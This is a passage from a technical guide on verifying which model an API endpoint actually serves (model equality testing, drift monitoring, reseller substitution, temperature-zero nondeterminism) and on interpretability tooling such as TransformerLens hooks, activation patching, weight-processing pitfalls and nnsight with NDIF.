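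A hidden system prompt can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. If a host instructs a model to decline medical questions, a researcher who looks for the cause of the refusals in a downloaded copy, without that prompt, will not find it. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X received answers from a version of xAI's Grok whose system prompt had been changed without announcement. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

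Software errors can have similar effects. Bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

### Model equality testing

Gao and colleagues treated the question of what an endpoint serves as a two-sample testing problem. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the published weights, and collects several completions of each prompt from both. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of completions come from the same distribution. Because completions are sampled randomly, individual ones will differ even if the null hypothesis is true, so the auditor tests whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain.

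Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It compares how similar completions are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. If both sets come from the same model, a completion from the endpoint should resemble the reference completions as much as they resemble each other. For a given prompt, let $P$ be the distribution of reference completions, $Q$ the distribution of the endpoint's completions, and $k(y, y')$ a score for the similarity of two completions. Then

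$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\, y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random pairs. The auditor averages the result over all prompts. The similarity score that worked best counts the positions at which two completions have the same token:

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

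Here $L$ is the maximum length, and the term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't.

For example, on a prompt with a one-token answer, the reference copy might return "Seattle" 90% of the time and "Washington" 10% of the time, while the endpoint's split is 60% to 40%. Two reference answers match with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, two endpoint answers with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, and one answer from each with probability $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.58$. The MMD is therefore $0.82 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.58 = 0.18$. If the endpoint's split were also 90% to 10%, all three probabilities would be 0.82 and the MMD would be zero.

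An MMD estimated from a limited sample is rarely exactly zero. To find out how large it can get by chance, the auditor can repeatedly draw two samples from the reference copy and compute their MMD, or pool the completions from both sources, shuffle them into two new groups many times and compute the MMD between the groups each time. If chance seldom gives a value as large as the observed one, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

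The score compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. Suppose one model answers "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" half the time, and another answers "New Angeles" and "Los York" equally often. Each word is equally common in its position for both models, so the MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues accepted this weakness because scores without it needed many more samples.

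The researchers first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt, it had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to text to recognise it later. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

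"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 endpoints from nine companies in summer 2024. The endpoints offered the 8B and 70B versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Eleven failed, meaning their outputs differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed on every set of prompts. The outputs of its Llama 3 8B endpoint were about as far from those of the published weights as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

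The test can't explain such a gap, which could come from quantisation or from a wrongly implemented temperature setting. Passing it isn't proof of identical weights either. Together AI passed every test, although it was one of only two companies that disclosed changes that could alter the outputs, in its case quantisation. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper states that he did the work in his role at Stanford and that no provider saw the results before publication.)

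### Audits since 2024

The figure of 11 in 31 is out of date. Anyscale, one of the nine companies, withdrew its endpoints in August 2024. Later work has examined how easily a host could evade such a test and how often endpoints change.

Cai and colleagues found that a host could defeat the test by substituting only some of the answers. When 20% of the completions came from an 8-bit version and the rest from the original, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. For smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every completion came from the 8-bit version, much worse than Gao and colleagues had reported. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also warns that benchmark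 scores alone can't expose hidden substitutions.

Other audits have looked for drift, or changes over time at the same endpoint. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the log-probabilities of the reply's first token. They flagged a change when these values shifted far more than they normally fluctuated. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes were in open-weight models.

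Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, which partly explains the count of 34. But the rates also differ, with one suspected change in 9.7 endpoint-years for OpenAI and xAI and 36 in 33.1 for the other eight providers. An endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for one year.

The researchers could not confirm what had changed. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. Some changes may be harmless. At one endpoint, for example, the probabilities stayed the same and only the decoded tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

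Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned log-probabilities. Their 2026 method for detecting model changes needs only text. They find prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely, so the endpoint sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, even at temperature zero. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. They monitored 53 inexpensive endpoints this way for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. In one confirmed case, Together AI had replaced Mistral-7B.

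Researchers who buy access from resellers run a greater risk of being served a different model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they send requests. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They then tested 24 endpoints at three of the services with fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. In 11 cases the closest match was not the advertised model. At two services, for example, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

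A fingerprint match is only probable evidence that an endpoint runs the named model, and it doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its advertised name at all three services, yet it scored only about 37% on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues also checked model equality testing on their own endpoints, where they knew which model was running. It missed 18.67% of substitutions and raised false alarms in 4.67% of cases where there was no substitution.

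### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

The simplest audit compares the endpoint's text with text from a downloaded copy, with both at temperature zero so that the model always picks the token with the highest logit. Cai and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 100 prompts. The text from the API services never exactly matched the text from their own copy, so a mismatch is not evidence of substitution.

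One reason is the way computers add. They store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an example with the numbers $0.1$, $10^{20}$ and $-10^{20}$:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first sum, $0.1$ is lost because it is too small to change the stored digits of $10^{20}$. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so $0.1$ remains. A language model adds thousands of products to compute a single activation, so changing the order of addition can change the result slightly.

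The order of addition varies mainly because of changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Many people had assumed that the cause was the parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finishing at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time. Each core can compute a whole sum on its own when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and add the partial results, which changes the order. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which no individual user can see or control.

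These differences usually have no visible effect. But if two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can decide which ranks higher, and the rest of the output depends on that choice. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

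Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the relevant GPU routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. It measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, running on one GPU. The serving engine vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 sequences of about 100 tokens with its normal routines and 55 seconds with the new ones. An improved attention routine reduced this to 42 seconds, 62% longer than normal. The lab had put little effort into optimising the code, so the slowdown could shrink further.

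Only the host can install this fix, and it doesn't guarantee the same results across machines, since a different GPU type or software version may still round differently. For similar reasons, two interpretability tools, or a tool and a serving engine, can compute numerically different activations from the same weights.

### What researchers can do

Researchers can request a fixed version of a model, such as one with a date in its name, rather than a name that the provider can redirect to newer versions. This removes one source of drift, but providers can still replace a versioned model, as Together AI did with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Researchers also can't tell from the name what precision or system prompt the provider uses. Where several companies host the same model, researchers should also record which one served each request.

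Repeated samples are necessary even at temperature zero, because a prompt like the Feynman one can produce many different texts and a single run shows only one. When comparing two prompts, it helps to alternate them over the same period. If the researcher runs one prompt in March and the other in May, a model change in April will look like an effect of the wording.

Researchers who can run an open model's weights, even briefly, can collect a reference distribution and apply Gao and colleagues' test to their own prompts. Each of the 2024 audits cost less than a dollar in API fees. The best safeguard for a study of internals is to reproduce the behaviour on the downloaded copy before looking for its cause. For a closed model, the only available reference is usually an earlier sample from the same API. Researchers can use it to detect a change, but not to check whether the first sample came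 from the advertised model.

Logging the date and time of every request, with the settings and full output, lets researchers check their results against later reports of changes or bugs. Regular monitoring can also be cheap. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that their hourly log-probability check costs 14 cents per endpoint per year at GPT-4.1's prices.

None of these precautions proves to researchers what a host ran. Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments, which are secure areas of a processor that can certify which code and weights are running. In their test on one GPU, this reduced total throughput by 15% with a single request and by 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. But only the host can set up these environments.

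Careful records also can't restore access to a model after its provider has retired it. Four of the 17 shadow APIs closed before Zhang and colleagues finished their paper, so results obtained through them can't be repeated there. When a company retires a closed model, outsiders can only reanalyse the outputs they saved. With an open-weight model, they can still run new experiments if someone has kept the weights. Anyone who downloaded Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, for example, can still run it, though without the host's exact software and settings.

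## TransformerLens: hooks on every component of a downloaded model

Researchers who have downloaded a model's weights still need software to access its activations, the values it computes on the way to an output. Standard libraries for running models return the output and normally discard most of these values. TransformerLens, a free Python library, can save activations and lets researchers replace them. Neel Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. He explains in *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* that there were good open-source tools for using and training models but very few for working out what happens inside them. He based much of the design on Garcon, Anthropic's own tool.

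### How a hook works

Most open models run in PyTorch, a programming library that represents a model as nested modules. The model contains blocks (TransformerLens's word for layers), and each block contains an attention module and an MLP. These contain smaller modules, such as the one that computes the attention queries by matrix multiplication. Each module takes in an array of numbers and returns another.

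A researcher can attach a function, called a hook, to any module's input or output. PyTorch calls the hook with the activation when the forward pass reaches that point. Later layers compute from the original activation if the hook returns nothing, or from a new array of the same shape if it returns one.

TransformerLens names every such point. The table shows some of the names for block 6, from TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*. Block numbers start at zero, so this is the seventh block.

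| What the researcher can read or replace | Hook name | Shape of the array |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream entering the block | `blocks.6.hook_in` | prompts × tokens × model width |
| Queries of each attention head | `blocks.6.attn.q.hook_out` | prompts × tokens × heads × head width |
| Attention pattern of each head | `blocks.6.attn.hook_pattern` | heads × tokens × tokens |
| MLP neurons before the non-linear function | `blocks.6.mlp.hook_pre` | prompts × tokens × neurons |
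| What the MLP adds to the residual stream | `blocks.6.mlp.hook_out` | prompts × tokens × model width |
| Logits | `unembed.hook_out` | prompts × tokens × vocabulary |

TransformerLens uses largely the same hook names across architectures, so an analysis written for GPT-2 can often run on Llama with little more than a change of model name.

Two functions cover most experiments. `run_with_cache` runs the model once and returns the logits and a cache of the activations at every hook point. `run_with_hooks` runs the model with the researcher's own functions attached at hook points, then removes them. Researchers can also attach a hook that stays in place until they reset it, which is convenient but can contaminate the next experiment if they forget. Hooks on the backward pass give access to gradients.

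A cache can use a lot of memory. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768 and 12 blocks with 12 heads each. For a 1,000-token prompt, the residual vectors entering its blocks contain about 9 million numbers, but the attention patterns contain 144 million because each head has one weight for every pair of tokens. At 32 bits per number, the patterns alone take up 576 MB. Researchers can limit the cache to the hook points they need or move it off the GPU.

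The list of names describes `blocks.6.attn.hook_out` in one place as the output of attention, $\text{Attn}(x)$, and in another as the residual stream after attention, $x + \text{Attn}(x)$. The two have the same shape but different values. In a standard transformer, a researcher can find out which one the hook returns by adding the hook's output to the block's input and the MLP's output. If the sum equals the block's output, the hook returns $\text{Attn}(x)$.

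### A patching experiment from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model stores the information that the country in question is France rather than Italy. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The clean prompt is "The capital of France is" and the corrupted prompt is "The capital of Italy is". They differ in one word and must have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one lines up with the same position in the other. The researcher compares the logits of " Paris" and " Rome" after "is". The leading space matters because tokenizers usually treat "Paris" and " Paris" as different tokens.

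The measure is the logit difference, the logit of " Paris" minus the logit of " Rome". It is 15.0 − 11.0 = 4.0 in the clean run and 10.5 − 13.5 = −3.0 in the corrupted run. After the softmax, " Paris" is therefore $e^{4} \approx 55$ times as likely as " Rome" in the clean run, and " Rome" is $e^{3} \approx 20$ times as likely as " Paris" in the corrupted run. Raising the logits of all cities equally would not change the measure.

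The researcher now saves the activations of the clean run, starts the corrupted run and replaces one vector in it, the residual stream entering block 6 at the position of the country:

```python
clean = "The capital of France is"
corrupted = "The capital of Italy is"
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)

def patch(activation, hook):
    activation[:, 4] = cache["blocks.6.hook_in"][:, 4]
    return activation

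logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.6.hook_in", patch)])
```

The patched run gives " Paris" a logit of 14.1 and " Rome" 11.5, a difference of 2.6. The recovery score expresses this as a share of the gap between the two original runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.6 - (-3.0)}{4.0 - (-3.0)} = \frac{5.6}{7.0} = 0.8$$

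A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Scores can fall outside this range, for example if the patch pushes the model further towards " Rome". Here, patching one of the six vectors entering block 6 restored 80% of the difference.

Repeating the patch at other places shows where the information goes:

| Input patched | At the country | At "is" |
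| --- | --- | --- |
| Block 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Block 6 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Block 11 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

In this example, most of the information about the country is still at the country's position at the input to block 6, and has reached the final position by block 11. Only attention moves information between positions, so the researcher would next patch the outputs of individual heads in blocks 6 to 10. Patching from the corrupted run into the clean one would instead test whether a particular activation is necessary for the right answer.

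The first row checks the setup. The prompts differ only at the country, so replacing that position before block 0 turns the corrupted run into the clean run and must give 1, apart from rounding. At "is" the two embeddings are identical, so the patch must give 0. Any other result means the code has an error.

Patching the wrong position is a likely error. Python counts from zero, but TransformerLens puts a beginning-of-sequence token at position 0, so the country, which is the fourth word, is at position 4. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, the library adds this token by default, even for models trained without one, because attention heads tend to use position 0 as a resting state. But its `generate` function, which writes longer replies, adds the token only if the model's own tokenizer does. A researcher who takes activations from `run_with_cache`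 and replies from `generate` could therefore be studying slightly different inputs.

`generate` can also return a cache of activations, which it computes in an extra pass over the finished text. These may not exactly match the activations that produced the reply. When the developers tested a tiny, randomly initialised Bamba model, the original code's attention outputs differed by up to 0.019 depending on whether it reused saved results for earlier tokens. That was enough to change the last token of the reply, because the top two candidates were only 0.0027 apart.

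### From rewritten models to wrapped ones

Until version 3.0, researchers loaded models through HookedTransformer, the library's own single transformer implementation. To support a new architecture, the library's developers had to express it in terms of this implementation and convert the published weights to fit. Interpretability code then worked the same way on every model, but each addition took a lot of work, and any difference from the original model could be a bug.

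The original is usually the version in Transformers, the standard library for running open models, maintained by the company Hugging Face. According to release notes reproduced in Safety's *Transformer-lens*, TransformerLens 2.9.0 brought some models closer to their behaviour in Transformers. Researchers who used those models in earlier versions were therefore studying models that behaved differently from the originals.

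Jonah Larson, the library's main maintainer since February 2026, announced a replacement called TransformerBridge on 17 April in *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026). TransformerBridge runs Hugging Face's own code for the model and attaches hooks to it through an adapter, which specifies where a given architecture keeps its embedding, attention, MLPs and normalisation. The developers now write one adapter per architecture instead of a new version of the model.

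Writing an adapter can still require care. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* describes how CodeGen, a code-generation model, stores its queries, keys and values in a single matrix. The matrix has four parts, each in the order query, value, key, whereas most models put the key second. An adapter that assumed the usual order would swap the keys and values, and PyTorch would raise no error because the two have the same shape.

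The bridge can also change the computation. It uses "eager" attention, which writes out the full attention pattern so that hooks can read it. The Transformers library uses a different routine by default for models such as Gemma 2. The two are mathematically equivalent but round differently, so their outputs can differ slightly.

For some architectures, the bridge also recomputes attention to offer hooks inside it, which brings back part of the old risk. While adding Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 in mid-2026, the developers found that this recomputation encoded token positions incorrectly for that model and changed its logits by up to 13.6. They corrected this in the same update and also fixed a bug that left dropout on. Dropout randomly sets some activations to zero during training and should be off afterwards, so affected models could give different answers to the same prompt. Results from earlier 3.x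 versions on models with non-zero dropout are worth rerunning.

TransformerBridge also lost the ability to start a forward pass at a middle layer, because Hugging Face's code controls the loop over layers. It can still stop a pass early. Patching the last block therefore takes a full forward pass, even though only that block's computation changes.

The developers plan to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*. It still works in 3.x, and the bridge accepts most of the old hook names. Once it is removed, anyone repeating an older study will need either an old version of the library or an equivalent setup in the new one.

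### How weight processing changes activations

HookedTransformer also rewrote a model's weights on loading to make the model easier to analyse. The rewritten model gives the same output probabilities, but many of its activations differ from the original's. Version 3.0 keeps the raw weights by default, and researchers who want the old processing have to call `enable_compatibility_mode` (TransformerLens migration guide).

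One change concerns LayerNorm, the normalisation step that many transformers apply before attention and before each MLP. Let $\bar{x}$ be the average of the entries of the residual vector $x$, $s(x)$ their standard deviation and $\mathbf{1}$ a vector of ones. Then

$$\text{LN}(x) = n(x) \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad n(x) = \frac{x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}}{s(x)}$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. (In practice the model also adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A matrix $W$ and a bias $b$ come next, so the model computes

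$$\text{LN}(x)W + b = n(x)\,\big(\text{diag}(\gamma)W\big) + (\beta W + b)$$

The library uses the right-hand side to fold the learned parts of LayerNorm into the next linear map. It replaces $W$ with $\text{diag}(\gamma)W$ and $b$ with $\beta W + b$, so LayerNorm only has to compute $n(x)$.

Suppose $x = (2, 2, 4, 4)$. Its average is 3 and its standard deviation is 1, so $n(x) = (-1, -1, 1, 1)$. Let $\gamma = (1, 2, 1, 3)$ and $\beta = 0$, and let the column of $W$ for one neuron be $(1, 1, 2, 1)$. Before folding, the normalised vector is $(-1, -2, 1, 3)$ and the neuron receives $-1 - 2 + 2 + 3 = 2$. After folding, the column is $(1, 2, 2, 3)$, the normalised vector is $(-1, -1, 1, 1)$, and the neuron again receives $-1 - 2 + 2 + 3 = 2$. But a hook after the normalisation now returns 1 instead of 3 in the last entry.

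Folding leaves the residual stream unchanged. Centring the writing weights, meaning the weights that attention and the MLPs use to add to the stream, does change it. From every vector that a component can add, the library subtracts the average of that vector's entries. Once it has done this for all the components and the embedding, the residual vector is $x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}$ instead of $x$. LayerNorm starts by subtracting the average anyway, so

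$$\text{LN}(x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}) = \text{LN}(x)$$

and everything downstream stays the same.

A probe reads the residual stream directly, without a LayerNorm in between. If it has weights $w$, its score changes to

$$w \cdot (x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}) = w \cdot x - \bar{x}\sum_j w_j$$

Suppose a probe has $w = (1, 1, 0, 0)$ and classifies a statement as true if the score is above 3. For $x = (2, 2, 4, 4)$, the score is 4 in the raw model and −2 in the centred one, so the classification changes even though the two models behave identically. The probe can be used on both models without changes only if its weights add up to zero or $\bar{x}$ is negligible. If $\bar{x}$ is about the same for every token, adjusting the threshold is enough. Otherwise, the researcher has to retrain the probe or convert the activations.

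An SAE has the same problem in every feature, because each feature begins with a weighted sum of the activation. Some features would turn on when they should be off, and others would stay off when they should be on. Steering is less affected. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the residual stream, LayerNorm gives the same result for $x + v$ as for $x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1} + v$, so centring doesn't change the effect on the output. It does matter if the researcher sets the steering strength as a percentage of the residual vector's length, because centring shortens the vector in the example from 6.3 to 2.

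Finally, the library centres the unembedding. If $u_i$ is the unembedding vector for token $i$ and $h$ the normalised final vector, the token's logit is $z_i = h \cdot u_i$. The library subtracts the average unembedding vector $\bar{u}$ from each $u_i$, which gives

$$z'_i = h \cdot (u_i - \bar{u}) = z_i - h \cdot \bar{u}$$

The subtracted number is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it. Subtracting it changes individual logits but not the differences between them, so the recovery score in the patching example would still be 0.8.

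Compatibility mode also moves the bias of the attention values out of the heads and into the bias of the whole attention layer. This is possible because each row of attention weights adds up to one, so the value bias always reaches a head's output in full. Patching a head's output from another run has the same effect with or without this change, because the bias is present in both runs or in neither. But setting the head's output to zero removes the bias in the raw model and leaves it in place in the processed model. Two researchers could therefore get different results from ablating the same head if only one of them used compatibility mode.

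The developers still recommend the old processing, applied through compatibility mode, for the logit lens and for direct logit attribution, which calculates how much each component adds to a token's score. In the raw model, a component can appear to contribute to a score through the average of its output's entries, even though the final LayerNorm removes that average.

### Where the processing goes wrong

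These equivalences depend on the architecture. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting their average. For $(2, 2, 4, 4)$ it divides by about 3.16, so the first entry becomes 0.63, but for the centred vector $(-1, -1, 1, 1)$ the first entry stays at −1. Centring the writing weights would therefore change what such a model computes. Gemma 2 passes its logits through a non-linear function that limits their size, so an offset added to every logit before that function no longer cancels in the softmax.

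The developers found a more serious case in Trinity-Nano, a model with 6 billion weights from Arcee AI. Its architecture has additional normalisation steps after attention and after each MLP, and folding changed the function the model computed. The loss, which is the average negative log-probability the model gives to the correct next token, rose from 2.34 to 10.87. The typical probability of the correct token therefore fell from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 50,000. A tiny version of the model with random weights had passed the developers' checks, and the real model had passed every check that used raw weights. The developers have since disabled folding for this architecture.

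StarCoder2, another model for writing programs, had a smaller error that was easier to miss. The library reshaped some biases incorrectly, so compatibility mode shifted log-probabilities by about 0.03. The automated checks did not detect this because the developers had run them without the comparison that uses compatibility mode. Researchers can check for such errors by comparing log-probabilities with and without processing on a few prompts before they read any activations.

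### Rounding errors in mixture-of-experts models

Even a mathematically correct rewriting of the weights changes the order and size of the numbers being added, so rounding makes the results slightly different. These differences stay small in most models but can grow suddenly in a mixture-of-experts model.

In such a model, each MLP layer contains several small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process that token. In Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI, two of eight experts process each token. Suppose the router's three highest scores are 1.500, 1.200 and 1.199. If rounding lowers the second score by 0.002, the third expert replaces the second. The two experts may produce very different vectors, so the layer's output may change by much more than 0.002. In a layer without routing, an error of 0.002 in the input would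 normally cause an error of similar size in the output.

The developers measured the effect in Mixtral at half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits. According to TransformerLens' *Special Cases*, the errors relative to the default model's logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. This is small next to the logit differences of 3 or 4 in the patching example. But a standard deviation is a poor guide to rare cases, and if only a few tokens switch experts, their errors could be much larger than 0.002.

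As a remedy, the developers suggest skipping the weight processing or using higher precision. In a patching study, it also helps to read the router's scores, if the adapter has a hook for them, because a patch can itself cause a token to switch experts. A researcher who doesn't check for this may attribute the result to the patched vector's direct effect on later layers.

### Listed models and verified models

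Version 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models. By mid-2026 the project's description listed more than 140 architecture families and 15,000 models. The update that added dozens of adapters lists Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic AI model, as co-author.

The registry lists a model if the library has an adapter for its architecture, whether or not anyone has tried to load the model. After a survey of Hugging Face on 7 July 2026, it listed 15,585 models, of which the developers had verified 1,109, or about 7%. The proportion may be higher among models that researchers use, because the developers tested popular ones first. The function `check_model_support` reports separately whether a model is listed and whether it is verified.

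The developers verify a model by running benchmarks in phases, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models module*. The benchmarks compare the bridge's outputs with those of the Hugging Face model, check that the hooks and cache work, and score the quality of the text the bridge generates. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* has columns for each model's status, text-quality score and verification date. The text-quality test is in English, so a low score for a translation model, for example, may not indicate a fault in the adapter.

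The 2026 tests ran on ordinary processors at 32 bits per weight, which limited them to models of roughly 10 billion weights. For larger models, the developers tested the adapter on a tiny model with the same structure. This kind of test missed the problem in Trinity-Nano.

| Status in mid-2026 | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Verified on a full-sized model | EXAONE 3.5 7.8B, StarCoder2 7B, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, Falcon Mamba 7B |
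| Adapter verified only on a tiny model | MiniMax-M2, Llama 4, Seed-OSS 36B, GLM-4.7-Flash |
| Experimental | Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 |
| Adapter exists, but not for some file formats | The 8-bit releases of Ministral 3, the packed release of BitNet |
| No adapter | 484 architectures in the July survey |

Many of the models in the table, including Llama 4 and MiniMax-M2, had no adapter in April. Adapters exist for gpt-oss, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1.

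Mamba models are state-space models, which replace attention with a fixed-size state that they update after every token. Hybrid models combine state-space layers with attention layers. When version 3.0 launched, Larson called the support for both kinds rough and a proof of concept. The developers have since added several of these models to the verification benchmarks, including Mamba, Qwen3.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H.

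The bridge's Mamba outputs match Hugging Face's exactly. A Mamba layer has no attention pattern, so the hooks expose only its internal projections. For Mamba-2, the library can calculate an equivalent attention matrix to compare with a transformer's. In hybrid models, functions that analyse attention weights cover only the attention layers.

### Training checkpoints, several GPUs and quantised models

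Some developers publish checkpoints from throughout a model's training. TransformerLens can load them for a set of models from Stanford and for Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained for studying checkpoints like these. The researcher selects a checkpoint by its training step or its place in the sequence. Running the patching experiment on each checkpoint would show when the model began to move the country's identity to the final position. For other models, a researcher can specify a revision of the files on Hugging Face, so that a later upload under the same name doesn't change which weights are loaded.

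Version 3.0 launched with less support for large models than earlier versions had. HookedTransformer could split a model across several GPUs, but the new loader had no setting for this. It also lacked the old options for loading only the first few layers and for changing the maximum input length. Larson planned to add multi-GPU and quantised loading within about three months.

Later 3.x versions do both, although the migration guide still describes the multi-GPU option as removed. The current loader accepts a number of GPUs, a map that assigns layers to devices, or a memory limit for each device. It also accepts a new maximum input length. To use a quantised model, the researcher loads it with Hugging Face's tools and then passes it to the bridge, so the activations are those of the quantised model. The option to load only the first layers has not returned.

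By default, the loader stores each weight in 32 bits, twice the memory of 16 bits. For the largest open models, some researchers instead use nnsight and NDIF to run hooks on a model hosted elsewhere, or add hooks to a serving engine.

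## nnsight and NDIF: experiments on models hosted by others

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 GB, but a server with eight 80 GB GPUs has only 640 GB of GPU memory. A researcher would need eleven such GPUs just to hold the weights. An ordinary hosted endpoint removes the need for this hardware, but it returns only text and sometimes a few log-probabilities.

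Researchers can use the Python library nnsight to write an experiment on a laptop and send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service. NDIF runs the experiment inside a copy of the model that it has already loaded. A group at Northeastern University develops both nnsight and NDIF, and the US National Science Foundation granted the university $9 million to set up NDIF.

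### A survey of which models researchers studied

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) reviewed the 411 works cited in a survey of interpretability research to find out which models researchers were using. They excluded works that were published before 2019, had no experiments on models, or covered only closed, custom or non-transformer models. For each of the remaining 184 papers, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40%, compared with about 78% for Llama 3 70B.

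More capable open models were available by then, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure may have held researchers back. Timing may also have played a part, since researchers publishing in early 2023 had probably chosen their models months before. They may also have preferred small models because running thousands of interventions on them takes little compute, and because they could compare their results with earlier work on the same model.

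The group also compared the median size of the models studied with that of the open models released in the same year. The median released model was 2.7 times as large as the median studied model in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large in 2024. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe this as a growing gap, but the ratio varied between 4.8 and 67.7 from 2021 to 2023, so the growth was far from steady.

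These counts end in 2024 and are out of date. By June 2026, NDIF claimed that more than 110 published papers had used NDIF or nnsight. That figure doesn't show whether the typical study now uses larger models, because researchers can also run nnsight with small models on their own machines.

### The intervention graph

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented a version of nnsight in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. This version treats an experiment as an addition to the model's computation graph. The graph's nodes are values and operations. Arrows lead from each value to the operations that use it, and from each operation to the value it produces. For example, the residual vector entering a layer is a value, and the layer's attention is an operation.

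The researcher's calculations form a second graph, the intervention graph. A getter is an arrow that carries a value from the model to one of the researcher's operations. A setter carries a value from the researcher's graph to an operation in the model, which uses it in place of the original value. Reading activations for a probe requires only getters. For steering, a getter fetches the residual vector, an operation adds the steering vector, and a setter returns the sum to the model.

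The combined graph must not contain a loop. Let $v$ and $a$ be a value and an operation in the model, and $v'$ and $a'$ a value and an operation in the intervention graph. The forbidden pattern is

$$v \to a' \to \dots \to v' \to a \to \dots \to v$$

A researcher cannot, in a single pass, read $v$, compute $v'$ from it and write $v'$ to a point that $v$ depends on. They can copy an activation from layer 5 into layer 20 in one pass, but copying one from layer 20 into layer 5 takes two, one to save the activation and another to insert it.

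Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues state the rule more strictly, forbidding any path from a setter's target $a$ to a getter's source $v$. Applied to a whole experiment, this would rule out their own example, which changes a middle layer and then reads the final output. The ban makes sense only when the getter's value feeds into the setter.

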